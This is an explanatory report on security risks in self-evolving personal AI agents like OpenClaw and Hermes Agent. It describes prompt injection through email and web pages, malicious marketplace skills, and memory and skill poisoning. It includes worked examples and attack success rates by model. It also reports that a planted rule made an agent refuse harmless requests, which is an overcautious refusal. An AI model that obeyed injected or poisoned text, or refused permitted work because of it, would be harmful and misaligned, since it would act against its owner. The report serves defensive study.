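# Security of self-evolving personal AI agents on home computers and cloud hosts

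## What is a self-evolving personal agent, and how does it run?

A personal agent is a program that uses a language model to act for one person, its owner, through that person's own accounts, files and messaging apps. The owner messages it on Telegram or WhatsApp, and it can reply, search the mailbox, edit documents, run commands and fill in web forms. It runs around the clock on a host, either a home computer or a rented server. A self-evolving agent can also change how it behaves later by rewriting the files that hold its memory, instructions and skills.

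*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenClaw the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. OpenClaw is open-source and was publicly released in November 2025, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of its weaknesses. The project was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot for a few days, and then OpenClaw. *Agent Loop* (OpenClaw, 2026), a chapter of the manual, still had "Clawdbot" in its heading at release 2026.1.24-1, and OpenClaw's revision history shows the current name first appearing in the chapter on 30 January 2026. Hermes Agent is another personal agent, made by the AI developer Nous Research. Mem0, which sells memory software for both agents, dates Hermes Agent's first tagged release to 12 March 2026 in its *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent memory comparison*.

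It is hard to know how many people run these programs. The survey reports that OpenClaw had over 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026, but a star is just a bookmark that takes one click to add. *Your Agent, Their Asset* cites a figure from the magazine HackMag of more than 220,000 deployed instances, which is closer to actual use, though one person can run several instances. For Hermes Agent there is only a proxy. In August 2026, the tracker Amplifying's *Hermes Agent* ranked it first among coding apps by the volume of text it sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models.

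### The parts

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a single long-lived process on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat. The owner's control apps connect to it through a network port that by default accepts traffic only from the same machine. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes" and give the agent access to their camera, screen recording or location. Hermes Agent also has a gateway, which Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes as one long-running process that links the agent to more than 20 messaging platforms.

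The gateway sends text to a separate language model backend, which may run on the same host or at a cloud provider, and receives text in return. OpenClaw works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, so an owner can change the model and keep everything else. The actions a model can take depend on its tools, which are functions the gateway offers it for reading and writing files, running shell commands, controlling a browser and sending messages.

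Owners extend an agent with skills and plugins, which pose different security risks. A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The model reads the instructions as text to learn a task, but the scripts run directly on the host, whether or not the model has inspected them. A plugin is code that the gateway loads into its own process, so it has all of the gateway's privileges. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a plugin can add text to the prompt, block a tool call, or alter a tool's result before the gateway saves it.

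The agent starts much of its work without a message from the owner. OpenClaw has a heartbeat, a prompt sent about every 30 minutes by default, and cron jobs for tasks that need an exact time. In July 2026, OpenClaw's default instruction file, *AGENTS.md*, suggested that the agent use heartbeats to check email, calendar and social media a few times a day. The file also lists work the agent can do without asking permission, including tidying its memory files and publishing its own changes to a code repository.

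### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner sends a Telegram message asking the agent to find the plumber's invoice in their mail and save it with the others. The gateway receives the message and matches it to a session, a conversation with its own history. Requests within one session run one after another.

Next the gateway assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. The model retains nothing from earlier requests, so the context must include any information it needs about the owner. OpenClaw combines its base prompt, the persistent files, the conversation so far and the new message. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the context lists only each skill's name, description and location, and the model opens the full SKILL.md when a task requires it.

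The gateway then sends the context to the model backend. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model can either write a reply or request a tool call, which is a structured line of text that names a tool and its parameters. Here it requests a search of the mailbox. The gateway checks that the parameters fit the tool's format, runs the search with the owner's account, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The second round opens the email, and the third saves the attachment. Each round is one model iteration, and a long task can take dozens.

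Finally, the model writes an answer, and the gateway delivers it to Telegram and stores the transcript. Before that, the model may also have used the file-writing tool to change the agent's own files, for example to note which folder the owner keeps invoices in. The next session loads that note, so the agent goes straight to the folder. This loop makes personalisation possible, but it also allows state poisoning, in which somebody else gets a harmful note into the same files.

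The example also shows why such agents are open to prompt injection, which is text in a message, page or file that the model treats as an instruction although the owner never gave it. The plumber's email enters the same context as the owner's request, and the model has to work out from the wording alone which sentences are instructions. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes an agent that is asked to summarise a web page containing hidden text that tells it to disclose what else is in its context. If the model complies, the summarising task no longer determines what the agent does.

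The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their harmful effect, but studies define success differently. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful act without first asking for confirmation. They verify the outcome outside the agent, for example by checking that the email reached the target address, that the payment service Stripe confirmed the refund, or that the file is gone from the disk. A study that counted every attempted tool call would get a higher rate for the same agent.

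### The files that shape the agent

OpenClaw keeps most of its persistent state as plain text in a folder called the workspace. The table follows the file map in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, as of November 2026.

| File | What it holds | What an edit changes | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | How the agent speaks and where it draws lines | Every session |
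| IDENTITY.md | Name, character, emoji | How it presents itself | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships, current projects | What it assumes about the owner | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, use of memory, notes on local tools | How it works and when it should ask first | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | What it takes to be true | Private sessions with the owner only |
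| memory/ | One log per day | What it can recall of recent events | Recent days at the start, older ones by search |
| skills/ | Procedures and scripts | Which tasks it can do, and by what method | The list always, the full text on demand |

*Your Agent, Their Asset* sorts these files into three groups: identity (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md), knowledge (MEMORY.md) and capability (the skills). Configuration, credentials and transcripts are stored in a separate folder outside the workspace.

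That separation is weak because the workspace is only the folder where tools start, and a tool that receives a full path can reach other files on the host. OpenClaw warns that the workspace is "not a hard sandbox". The written rules are not strictly enforced either. The default AGENTS.md tells the agent never to pass on private data and to ask before it sends email, but these instructions only guide the model. OpenClaw calls the safety rules in the prompt "advisory" and recommends tool restrictions, approval prompts and sandboxing to owners who want hard enforcement.

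A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can use, regardless of the model's output. Its policy is the set of written rules it enforces. Many of these rules cover egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox or the host, because an attacker has to send stolen data out. OpenClaw can run its tools in its own sandbox, while Nvidia's OpenShell and NemoClaw place the agent itself inside one.

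### How the agent rewrites itself

These agents normally evolve through changes to the text files that the language model reads at the start of the next session, without any retraining of the model itself. An owner can open the files to see what the agent has "learned". The changes also survive a switch to another model, because the new model receives the same files.

A self-evolving agent sometimes rewrites its own files because its instructions tell it to. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md tells the agent to record lessons in that file or in the relevant skill, and to write down its mistakes so it doesn't repeat them. It also tells the agent to review the daily logs every few days and move what is worth keeping into MEMORY.md.

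OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes "learned skills", procedures that the agent writes for itself and that OpenClaw stores separately from skills the owner installs. The agent can save one during a task. The November 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Self-learning* also describes a background review, which starts once a session has run ten model iterations since the last review and the gateway has then been idle for about 30 seconds. The same model reviews a copy of the conversation, with access only to the skill-editing tool. It may make at most one change, and it is supposed to keep only methods for tasks that the owner will ask for again. The change takes effect immediately. OpenClaw saves the previous version, and the owner can undo the edit, but notices in messaging channels are off by default, so an owner who uses only Telegram may never see one.

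This recent default reverses an earlier one. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* still described the feature as experimental and disabled. In July, OpenClaw's *Self-learning* described it as off unless the owner enabled it, with every learned procedure requiring approval. OpenClaw had given a good reason for this caution, which was that an owner can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does all its future work. By September, OpenClaw listed automatic learning as the default. An unofficial guide, also titled *Skill Workshop*, reports that in release 2026.10.4 the background review edited skills directly and kept no snapshots to roll back to. OpenClaw added the saved versions and the undo button later, and owners can choose a "propose" mode to approve background changes first. By default, however, owners can only undo changes after they happen,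 which helps only if somebody notices a problem.

Hermes Agent follows the same principle but has smaller memory limits. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes two files, MEMORY.md, which holds up to 2,200 characters, and USER.md, which holds up to 1,375. OpenClaw by default allows most of its files 20,000 characters each. Hermes loads its two files as a frozen snapshot when a session starts. If the agent edits them during the session, the edit is saved to disk immediately but enters the prompt only in the next session, according to a copy of the manual hosted by Mintlify. As of May 2026, OpenClaw reloaded its files into the context on every turn, so an edit could take effect within the same conversation.

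The two programs have become similar in how they handle skills. Hermes can create, update and delete its own skills, which Nous Research's *Skills System* calls the agent's "procedural memory". In CodeCut's hands-on trial, *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, the agent repaired a data-cleaning script and then reported, unprompted, that it had saved the approach as a skill. Both programs also have a /learn command that turns a manual, a web page or the current conversation into a skill, so text from the internet can become a standing procedure for the agent.

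They differ more in how they maintain skills. By default, Hermes's curator only sets aside unused skills. Nous Research says that letting a model merge and restructure them is optional because it costs money and makes broad changes. The owner can also pin a skill, which locks it against both the curator and the agent. OpenClaw's reviewer merges overlapping skills in its automatic mode, and a daily job condenses a skill that has grown too long. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* advertises "the only agent with a built-in learning loop", but OpenClaw now has one by default.

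### Where the agent and the model run

Three layouts are common. In the first, the agent and the model both run on the owner's machine. For example, Nous Research notes that Hermes Agent accepts any model server that uses OpenAI's request format, so the server can run on the same computer. Prompts then don't have to leave the computer, but the owner can use only models that the hardware can run.

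In the second layout, the agent runs on a home computer and calls a model in the cloud. Wang, Tu and their colleagues tested this setup by running OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail and Stripe, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The files and tools stay on the home computer, but every model call sends the provider the assembled context, including the contents of the persistent files and the latest tool results.

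In the third, both are in the cloud. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a research group's agents on virtual machines at the hosting company Fly.io, and Nous Research promotes running Hermes Agent on a five-dollar-a-month rented server that the owner reaches only through Telegram. The agent then can't directly reach the family computer, but the keys to the owner's accounts are stored on a machine that belongs to someone else.

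## How can outsiders reach and steer the agent?

An outsider can influence the agent without breaking into the host, wherever the agent runs. Hostile material can arrive as text the agent reads, a skill from a public marketplace, or a plugin the gateway loads. An attacker might also get in through a gateway left open to the internet or a bug in the gateway's software, but that risk depends largely on the host.

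The routes differ in how much control the model has over what happens. A skill has three rows in the table because its instructions, scripts and setup steps run in different places.

| What arrives | What the attacker controls | What accepts it | Can the model refuse? | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, web page, document or group message | The wording | The gateway or a tool, which adds it to the context | Yes, but not reliably | The tools available in that session |
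| A skill's instructions | Its name, description and SKILL.md | The gateway lists the skill, and the model opens it | Yes, but they look like directions for a task the owner wants | The tools available in that session |
| A skill's scripts | The code | The host, when the agent runs a script | Only before the script starts | The files, credentials and network access of the process that runs it |
| A skill's setup steps | A download or command | The owner, who runs it by hand | No | The owner's user account |
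| A plugin | The code | The gateway, when it loads the plugin | No | Everything the gateway process can do |

### Text the agent reads

An attacker using this route only has to get the agent to read their text, by sending an email, editing a web page, sharing a document or joining a group chat. The text then enters the same context as the owner's request, as the plumber's email did.

An attacker's message takes effect only if the model acts on it, so the model can refuse at every iteration. But whether it refuses depends on how it interprets the wording, and the attacker can reword the message and send it again. If the model complies, the attacker can use whatever tools the agent has in that session, and through them the owner's accounts.

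Everyone in a group chat can write to the agent. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md only in private sessions with the owner, which limits what a stranger in the group can get the agent to repeat. This limit doesn't help much if the agent can still search the owner's mailbox from the group session.

Hostile text can also reach the agent through a harmless skill. If a skill summarises forum posts, for example, anyone who can post on the forum can get text to the agent. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a technical report from the security company Snyk by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, fetch content from third parties. So did 9% of the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh.

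### Skills from a marketplace

A skill gives an attacker more access because the owner has chosen to install it. According to Snyk (2026), an OpenClaw skill inherits the agent's access to the shell, file system, and stored credentials, its ability to send messages, and its memory that persists between sessions. In early February 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old.

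The largest known campaign barely used the agent. The security company Koi, which named it ClawHavoc, described skill pages that looked professional and promised something useful, such as YouTube summaries or a cryptocurrency tracker, but had a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't look inside. On a Mac, it was a command that, when pasted into the terminal, installed Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that collects passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and Telegram chats.

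In a report on a similar skill that posed as a Google tool, Snyk points out that the owner, not the agent, runs this code. Neither a sandbox around the agent nor a cautious model then helps. Most known cases use this method. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test collection of malicious skills, found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 examples from ClawHub. Some agents may follow such instructions themselves if they have a shell and nobody has told them to ask first.

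Other attackers hid harmful code in scripts that otherwise worked. Koi found two skills for the betting site Polymarket that performed real market searches, but a line deep in the code gave the attacker remote control of the machine. A weather skill read the agent's file of API keys and sent it to an outside address. In these cases the model receives only a request to search a market or check the weather, so it has little to refuse.

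A skill can do harm without containing any code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last written step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". An attacker can also put wording in the skill's description, which is always in the model's context and so can reach the model even in sessions that have nothing to do with that skill.

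A skill's publisher may also keep control after installation. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offered a skill that told the agent to check regularly for a new version and download the skill's instructions again. Whoever ran the site could therefore change the behaviour of every agent that used the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present this as a dangerous design, not as an attack they observed.

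Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what the owner approves and what a skill does. The owner approves a short description once, and the skill can then use its permissions without further approval.

### Plugins inside the gateway

A plugin's code runs as part of the gateway, so an attacker who supplies one can use the gateway's connections to the owner's messaging accounts and any credentials the gateway can read. The attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model first. The owner's decision to install the plugin is the last real check on it.

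A hostile plugin could also deceive the model by changing the prompt to include an instruction that appears to come from the gateway. OpenClaw's tool sandbox doesn't contain plugins, because they run in the gateway. A sandbox around the whole agent, as in Nvidia's OpenShell, at least encloses them. Koi and Snyk counted malicious skills, not plugins, so their figures don't measure how common malicious plugins are.

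### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) identified three capabilities that together make it possible for an outsider to steal data through an agent. The agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data away. A personal agent with a mailbox has all three from the start, because the mailbox holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send replies.

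Suppose an owner asks the agent to sort the family's new email every morning, and the mailbox contains last year's tax return. A window cleaner's advertisement arrives with a hidden request, in white text on a white background, to find the tax return and forward it to the sender. If the model treats this request as an instruction, the agent finds the return and sends it.

Removing any one of the three elements stops this leak. If the agent has its own mailbox and the owner forwards only the mail it needs, the model may still obey the hidden line, but the mailbox won't contain the tax return. If the agent never opens mail from strangers, the hidden line never enters the model's context. If the agent cannot send data out of the house, it may find the tax return and mention it to the owner, but the sender won't receive any of it.

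Each element is hard to remove completely. An agent without an email tool can still leak data if it can open web pages, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. A list of trusted senders helps, but friends can forward malicious messages, and attackers can take over friends' accounts. The separate mailbox is probably the best of the three for a household, though it protects less each time the owner forwards something sensitive to it.

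The same reasoning applies to hostile code, but the limits on files and egress have to apply to the process that runs it. A script in a skill can read a file and send it away without using the model's tools, so taking a tool off the model's list won't stop it.

The trifecta also covers only leaks. An agent with no private data can still follow a stranger's instructions to delete files or spend money. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a ClawHub skill that directed agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token. The publisher could buy at the lowest price before the agents received any tokens, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The scheme did not require any secret to leave a user's computer. An injected instruction can also be saved in persistent state and take effect in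 a later session where the missing element of the trifecta is present.

### How many marketplace skills are malicious?

The published answers range from well under 1% to more than a quarter, mostly because the studies counted different things. The table adds two works to those already named. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills to see what they did. *From Instructions to Exploits*, published in October 2026, covers ClawHub as of April. The figure of 1,184 comes from Antiy, the Chinese antivirus company that published *ClawHavoc*.

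| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Skills with at least one vulnerability | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 from the same two sites | Malicious skills, confirmed by running them | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills, each checked by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
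| Antiy, 5 February 2026 | Every package ever on ClawHub, including removed ones | Malicious packages | 1,184 |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | Malicious skills, confirmed by test runs and manual review | 627 (0.9%) |

Koi and Antiy published within days of each other, but Koi audited the marketplace as it stood, while Antiy also counted packages that ClawHub had already deleted. Antiy traced all 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 1,067, so Antiy's count reflects how fast a few people could upload more than how many attackers there were. By 16 February, Koi had raised its running total to 824, while the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

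Snyk's count of 76 is much lower than either, although it dates from the same week. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say it is an undercount because they scanned only a scraped copy of the marketplace, which may explain part of the gap. The sources also disagree about individual accounts. Snyk attributes more than 40 skills to one publisher for whom Antiy lists 19.

Snyk's headline, "1467 Malicious Payloads", is also confusing, because the text gives 1,467 as the number of skills with a security flaw of any severity, including 534 with a critical one. The share of ClawHub skills containing hard-coded passwords or keys is 10.9% in the post but 0.7% in the later technical report. Koi, Antiy, Snyk and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, which is a reason to check what each number measures before repeating it.

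The most important distinction is between vulnerable skills, which have a weakness that somebody could exploit, and malicious skills, which are meant to harm the person who installs them. The 26.1% in *Agent Skills in the Wild* is the share of skills that are vulnerable, broadly defined. It includes skills that don't specify exact versions of the software they depend on, which is careless but common. Liu and colleagues say their method can't reliably separate malice from negligence, and they put the true share of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%.

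They also classed 5.2% of the skills as having high-severity patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent. An overlapping team, Liu and colleagues, then tested this kind of suspicion in the January study. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, and ran each in an isolated container with fake credentials. Only 762 showed suspicious behaviour while running, and manual review reduced these to 157. If 5.2% were a good estimate of the share of skills that are malicious, the team should have found thousands.

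The count of 157 probably misses some harmful skills on those sites. The team ran only skills that had already matched a pattern, and each container stopped after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before acting could have passed.

Yang and colleagues later disputed some of the 157 confirmed cases, finding clear intent to compromise the user in 95. They also reviewed the 703 ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*, which came to 193 after they removed duplicates, and judged 148 of these malicious.

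The October study is the best guide to ClawHub after the first wave because it combined a large snapshot with test runs and manual review. Its figure of 0.9% is far below Koi's 11.9%, but the methods differ too much for the two figures to show a trend. The marketplace probably did grow. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports under 2,000 skills when ClawHub opened in January and nearly 50,000 by April, so even a large campaign became a small share of the total.

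These figures don't measure how many owners were harmed. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still online, with 14,285 downloads in total, but people can download a package without following its setup steps, and publishers can inflate download counts.

### What ClawHub's scanning catches and misses

According to Antiy, ClawHub's maintainers first responded by removing skills by hand, and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting them. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once three different users had reported it. That works only after somebody has noticed a problem, and by early February publishers were adding several hundred skills a day.

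According to Unit 42, ClawHub then introduced automatic screening with VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, and its own ClawScan. It blocked downloads of skills that they flagged as malicious. ClawHub announced a partnership with Nvidia on 1 June. According to Yang and colleagues' November paper, it used Nvidia's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and a rule-based scanner of its own.

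*From Instructions to Exploits* reports that only 23 of its 627 malicious skills from the spring were still identifiable in the public registry when rechecked on 15 July, 19 of them labelled malicious and four suspicious. But removing a skill from the registry doesn't in itself uninstall it from computers that already have it.

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, and the automatic audit had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other. A third had its malicious command in a file padded with megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The other two contained no conventional malware for an antivirus engine to detect. One was the token scheme, and the other was presented as a financial adviser but contained instructions for the agent to always recommend products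 through the publisher's referral links.

Scanners can also miss the harmful part of a skill because they check the skill as published, and that part may be on another website or may not exist yet. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills depended on outside material that could change their behaviour at runtime. The financial adviser did too, downloading its list of products each time the agent used it.

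The scanners often disagree. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three of them on ClawHub's June listings: one that used a language model, one that matched fixed patterns in the files, and VirusTotal. The three disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. Two reviewers with security experience then judged a sample. Of the skills they thought needed attention, the scanners had flagged between 22% and 61%, depending on the scanner. These rates apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the team could match exactly. They don't measure how much malware the scanners missed, because the reviewers flagged any serious concern, not just malice.

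Yang and colleagues found that detectors sometimes fail because no rule covers the attack. In other cases, the detector finds the malicious instruction but rates it too low to block the skill, or a language model that reviews the findings dismisses a correct one. Detection accuracy also depends heavily on the language model used. On one set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

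False alarms are also a problem. In the study's SkillSpector reports, 45.8% of the ClawHub skills came with a recommendation not to install them. Detectors tend to flag any sensitive operation, such as reading a password, even when the skill needs it for its stated purpose. An owner who sees that warning on nearly half of skills will probably start to ignore it.

A better detector could still raise mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are rare. The most accurate detector overall in Yang and colleagues' tests was skill-vetter, a community tool that ClawHub doesn't run. With its best model, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones. If it checked 10,000 skills and 1% were malicious, roughly the share in the April snapshot, it would catch 93 of the 100 malicious skills but also flag about 624 harmless ones. Only about one warning in eight would be right,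 so someone would still have to read the flagged skills.

There is little sign that other users do this reading. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings in June had no stars or comments. Of the skills they could read, 85% contained text associated with privileged actions such as running commands, using the network or handling credentials.

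## How does one attack become a lasting change in the agent?

An instruction hidden in an email normally stops working when the session ends. In state poisoning, the agent saves the attacker's content in its persistent state and loads it again in later sessions, even if the owner has deleted the email.

The attack has an injection phase and a trigger phase. During injection, the attacker's content enters a memory file, an identity file or a skill, and often nothing else happens. The trigger may come weeks later, when the owner makes an ordinary request and the planted content causes the agent to do something harmful while carrying it out. Suppose the plumber's email had said that the owner wants a copy of every invoice sent to an "accountant" at an address the attacker controls. If the agent saved that as a preference, it could send the attacker a copy each time it filed an invoice. An owner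 who checked one of those later sessions would find a normal request and no hostile message.

### What the planted content changes

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang and colleagues describe one attack on each of three groups of agent files: knowledge, identity and capability. In all three cases, the agent refused the harmful act before the poisoning and carried it out afterwards.

The knowledge attack added a false entry to MEMORY.md saying that the owner regularly issued refunds. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded a batch of Stripe payments without asking. The agent would normally have treated this as a serious financial step, but the false history made the refunds look routine.

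In the identity attack, the researchers listed a web address in USER.md as the owner's backup location. A later message asked the agent to sync its API settings to the backup, and the agent uploaded the owner's credentials to that address. This kind of entry is harder to catch than a false refund history, which an owner could check against Stripe's records, because no outside record shows which backup site the owner prefers.

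The capability attack used a skill for looking up IP addresses. Its instructions were harmless, and its script returned the right answer, but the script also deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background. The model never read the script, so it had no part in the decision to delete the workspace.

Poisoning can also make an agent less useful without leaking or destroying anything. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a made-up rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent later cited it as a reason to refuse harmless requests.

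### The tests on a live agent

Wang and colleagues tried to cause 12 harmful outcomes on their live Mac Mini installation. Half were leaks of data such as a passport scan, medical notes or customer records. The others were actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as cancelling subscriptions, permanently deleting email, or sending a message that ended a contract. Stripe ran in test mode, and all emails went to addresses the researchers controlled.

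Each model was tested on 88 cases: 12 without poisoning, 24 with poisoned knowledge, 26 with poisoned identity and 26 with poisoned capability. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 33.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
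| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Average | 24.6 | 74.4 | 64.3 | 68.3 |

Poisoning any one group of files raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but poisoning any one group still more than tripled its rate.

The study counts any pause to ask the owner as a defence, even a request for missing information. In this respect, its attack success rates err on the low side, because an owner in a hurry might well say yes when the agent asks whether to go ahead with the usual refunds.

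In other respects the set-up favours the attacker. The capability cases begin with the malicious skill already installed, so they don't measure how often owners install one. The test program also sent its prompts over Telegram, the owner's channel, and the knowledge and identity attacks told the agent directly what to record. The results therefore show what happens once an attacker's text reaches the agent as if it came from the owner, but they don't show how often a stranger's email would have the same effect.

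Half of the knowledge cases placed the false fact earlier in the same conversation rather than in a file. Opus 4.6 acted on 40% of these false facts, but on 80% of those already in MEMORY.md. It seems to give more weight to its memory file than to what somebody has just told it.

The capability average for Opus 4.6 combines two rates that are even further apart. The attack succeeded in 3.3% of cases when the harmful instruction was text in SKILL.md, but every time when it was code in a script. GPT-5.4 sometimes read a script and refused to run it, which reduced the attack success rate for scripts to 77.1%. A more careful model can therefore protect the owner quite well against hostile text, but not against code it doesn't read.

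### Why the two phases don't simply multiply

Wang and colleagues also measured the phases separately. Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4% of the harmful edits to its identity files. With the harmful content in place, it carried out the harmful act in 60.8% of cases. Multiplying these rates gives about 40%, but the measured rate for the whole attack was only 33.1%.

The figures don't match because the 60.8% comes from separate runs in which the researchers put the content into the files before the session began. Those runs used the researchers' exact wording, whereas in the full attack Opus wrote the entry itself, possibly in a weaker form. The separate runs could also include edits that Opus would have rejected, which may have been more dangerous. In the full attack, harm followed about 51% of the accepted edits (0.331 ÷ 0.654).

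Some of the gap may be chance. For Sonnet 4.5, the same multiplication gives 83%, slightly below the measured 85.4%. The 33.1% is the better estimate of an attacker's chances from the start, while the 60.8% is closer to the risk for an owner whose files already contain the planted text.

### Defences made of text

The researchers tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack rates. The first added safety facts to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second added general safety rules to AGENTS.md. The third installed a security skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential act. The agent checks, for example, whether the owner clearly requested the act, whether it can be undone, and whether a word like "routine" makes a serious act sound minor.

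| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Safety facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Safety rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| GuardianClaw, installed only | 16.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| GuardianClaw, loaded at the start of each session | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

GuardianClaw worked best, probably because it makes the agent examine what it is about to do. The agent can then notice that it is about to refund every recent customer, even if it hasn't noticed that a memory is false. Capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because a checklist for the model has no effect on a script the model doesn't inspect.

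The security skill also worked only when the researchers loaded it at the start of the session. When they only installed it, the agent didn't open it on its own, even before sensitive operations listed in the skill's description. Installing a security skill without loading it therefore gives an owner little protection.

### Learning against protection

The fourth defence, file protection, was a paragraph in AGENTS.md instructing the agent to show the owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. Averaged over the four models, this cut the share of malicious edits that the agents accepted from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also cut the share of legitimate updates they accepted from 100% to about 6%. No model accepted more than 13.2% of the legitimate updates, and Sonnet 4.5 accepted a slightly larger share of the malicious edits (16.8%) than of the legitimate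 ones.

Wang and colleagues see a basic tradeoff between learning and safety, because the agent learns through the same files that the attacker wants to change. The text of an update often doesn't show whether it is legitimate or malicious. A true refund policy and a false one can look the same, and the researchers deliberately gave their legitimate prompts the same structure as the attacks. To tell the difference, the agent would need to know who wrote the text or whether it is true.

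However, the instruction told the agents to hold back changes until the owner approved them, so an agent that obeyed would hold back legitimate changes too. Much of the fall from 100% to 6% may just be agents waiting for an answer. An owner who replied to each proposal could still teach the agent new things, but would be interrupted more often and would have to spot the bad proposals personally.

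The paper concludes that these vulnerabilities are "inherent to the agent architecture". Models from three companies showed a similar pattern, which suggests that OpenClaw's design matters more than the choice of model. But all four defences were text that the model could disregard, and none controlled which process could write to a file or what a script could do once it was running. The tests show that written advice isn't enough to protect OpenClaw as it was designed, but they don't rule out a safe design. Wang and colleagues themselves call for code signing, sandboxing and monitoring of running programs.

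### Newer models and attacks from outside

All four tested models now have successors. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) reused the same set of cases to compare defences, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its results don't show whether newer models do better. Other teams have designed their own attacks, which arrive in outside content and so also test whether a stranger can get text into memory.

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) hid false rules in emails, chat posts, forum posts and marketplace listings that OpenClaw read during a normal task, then started a new session with no attacker present. One rule added a hidden recipient to outgoing email, and another sent the agent to the wrong source for information. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84 of 120 with GPT-5.5. Across those two models plus GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus, it succeeded in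 372 of 480 trials (77.5%).

These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because the attacks differ and there were only four scenarios. Even so, they suggest that an ordinary model upgrade probably won't solve the problem. The hidden recipient is also hard for an owner to notice, because with Sonnet 4.6 the agent still completed the owner's email task in every trial where that attack succeeded.

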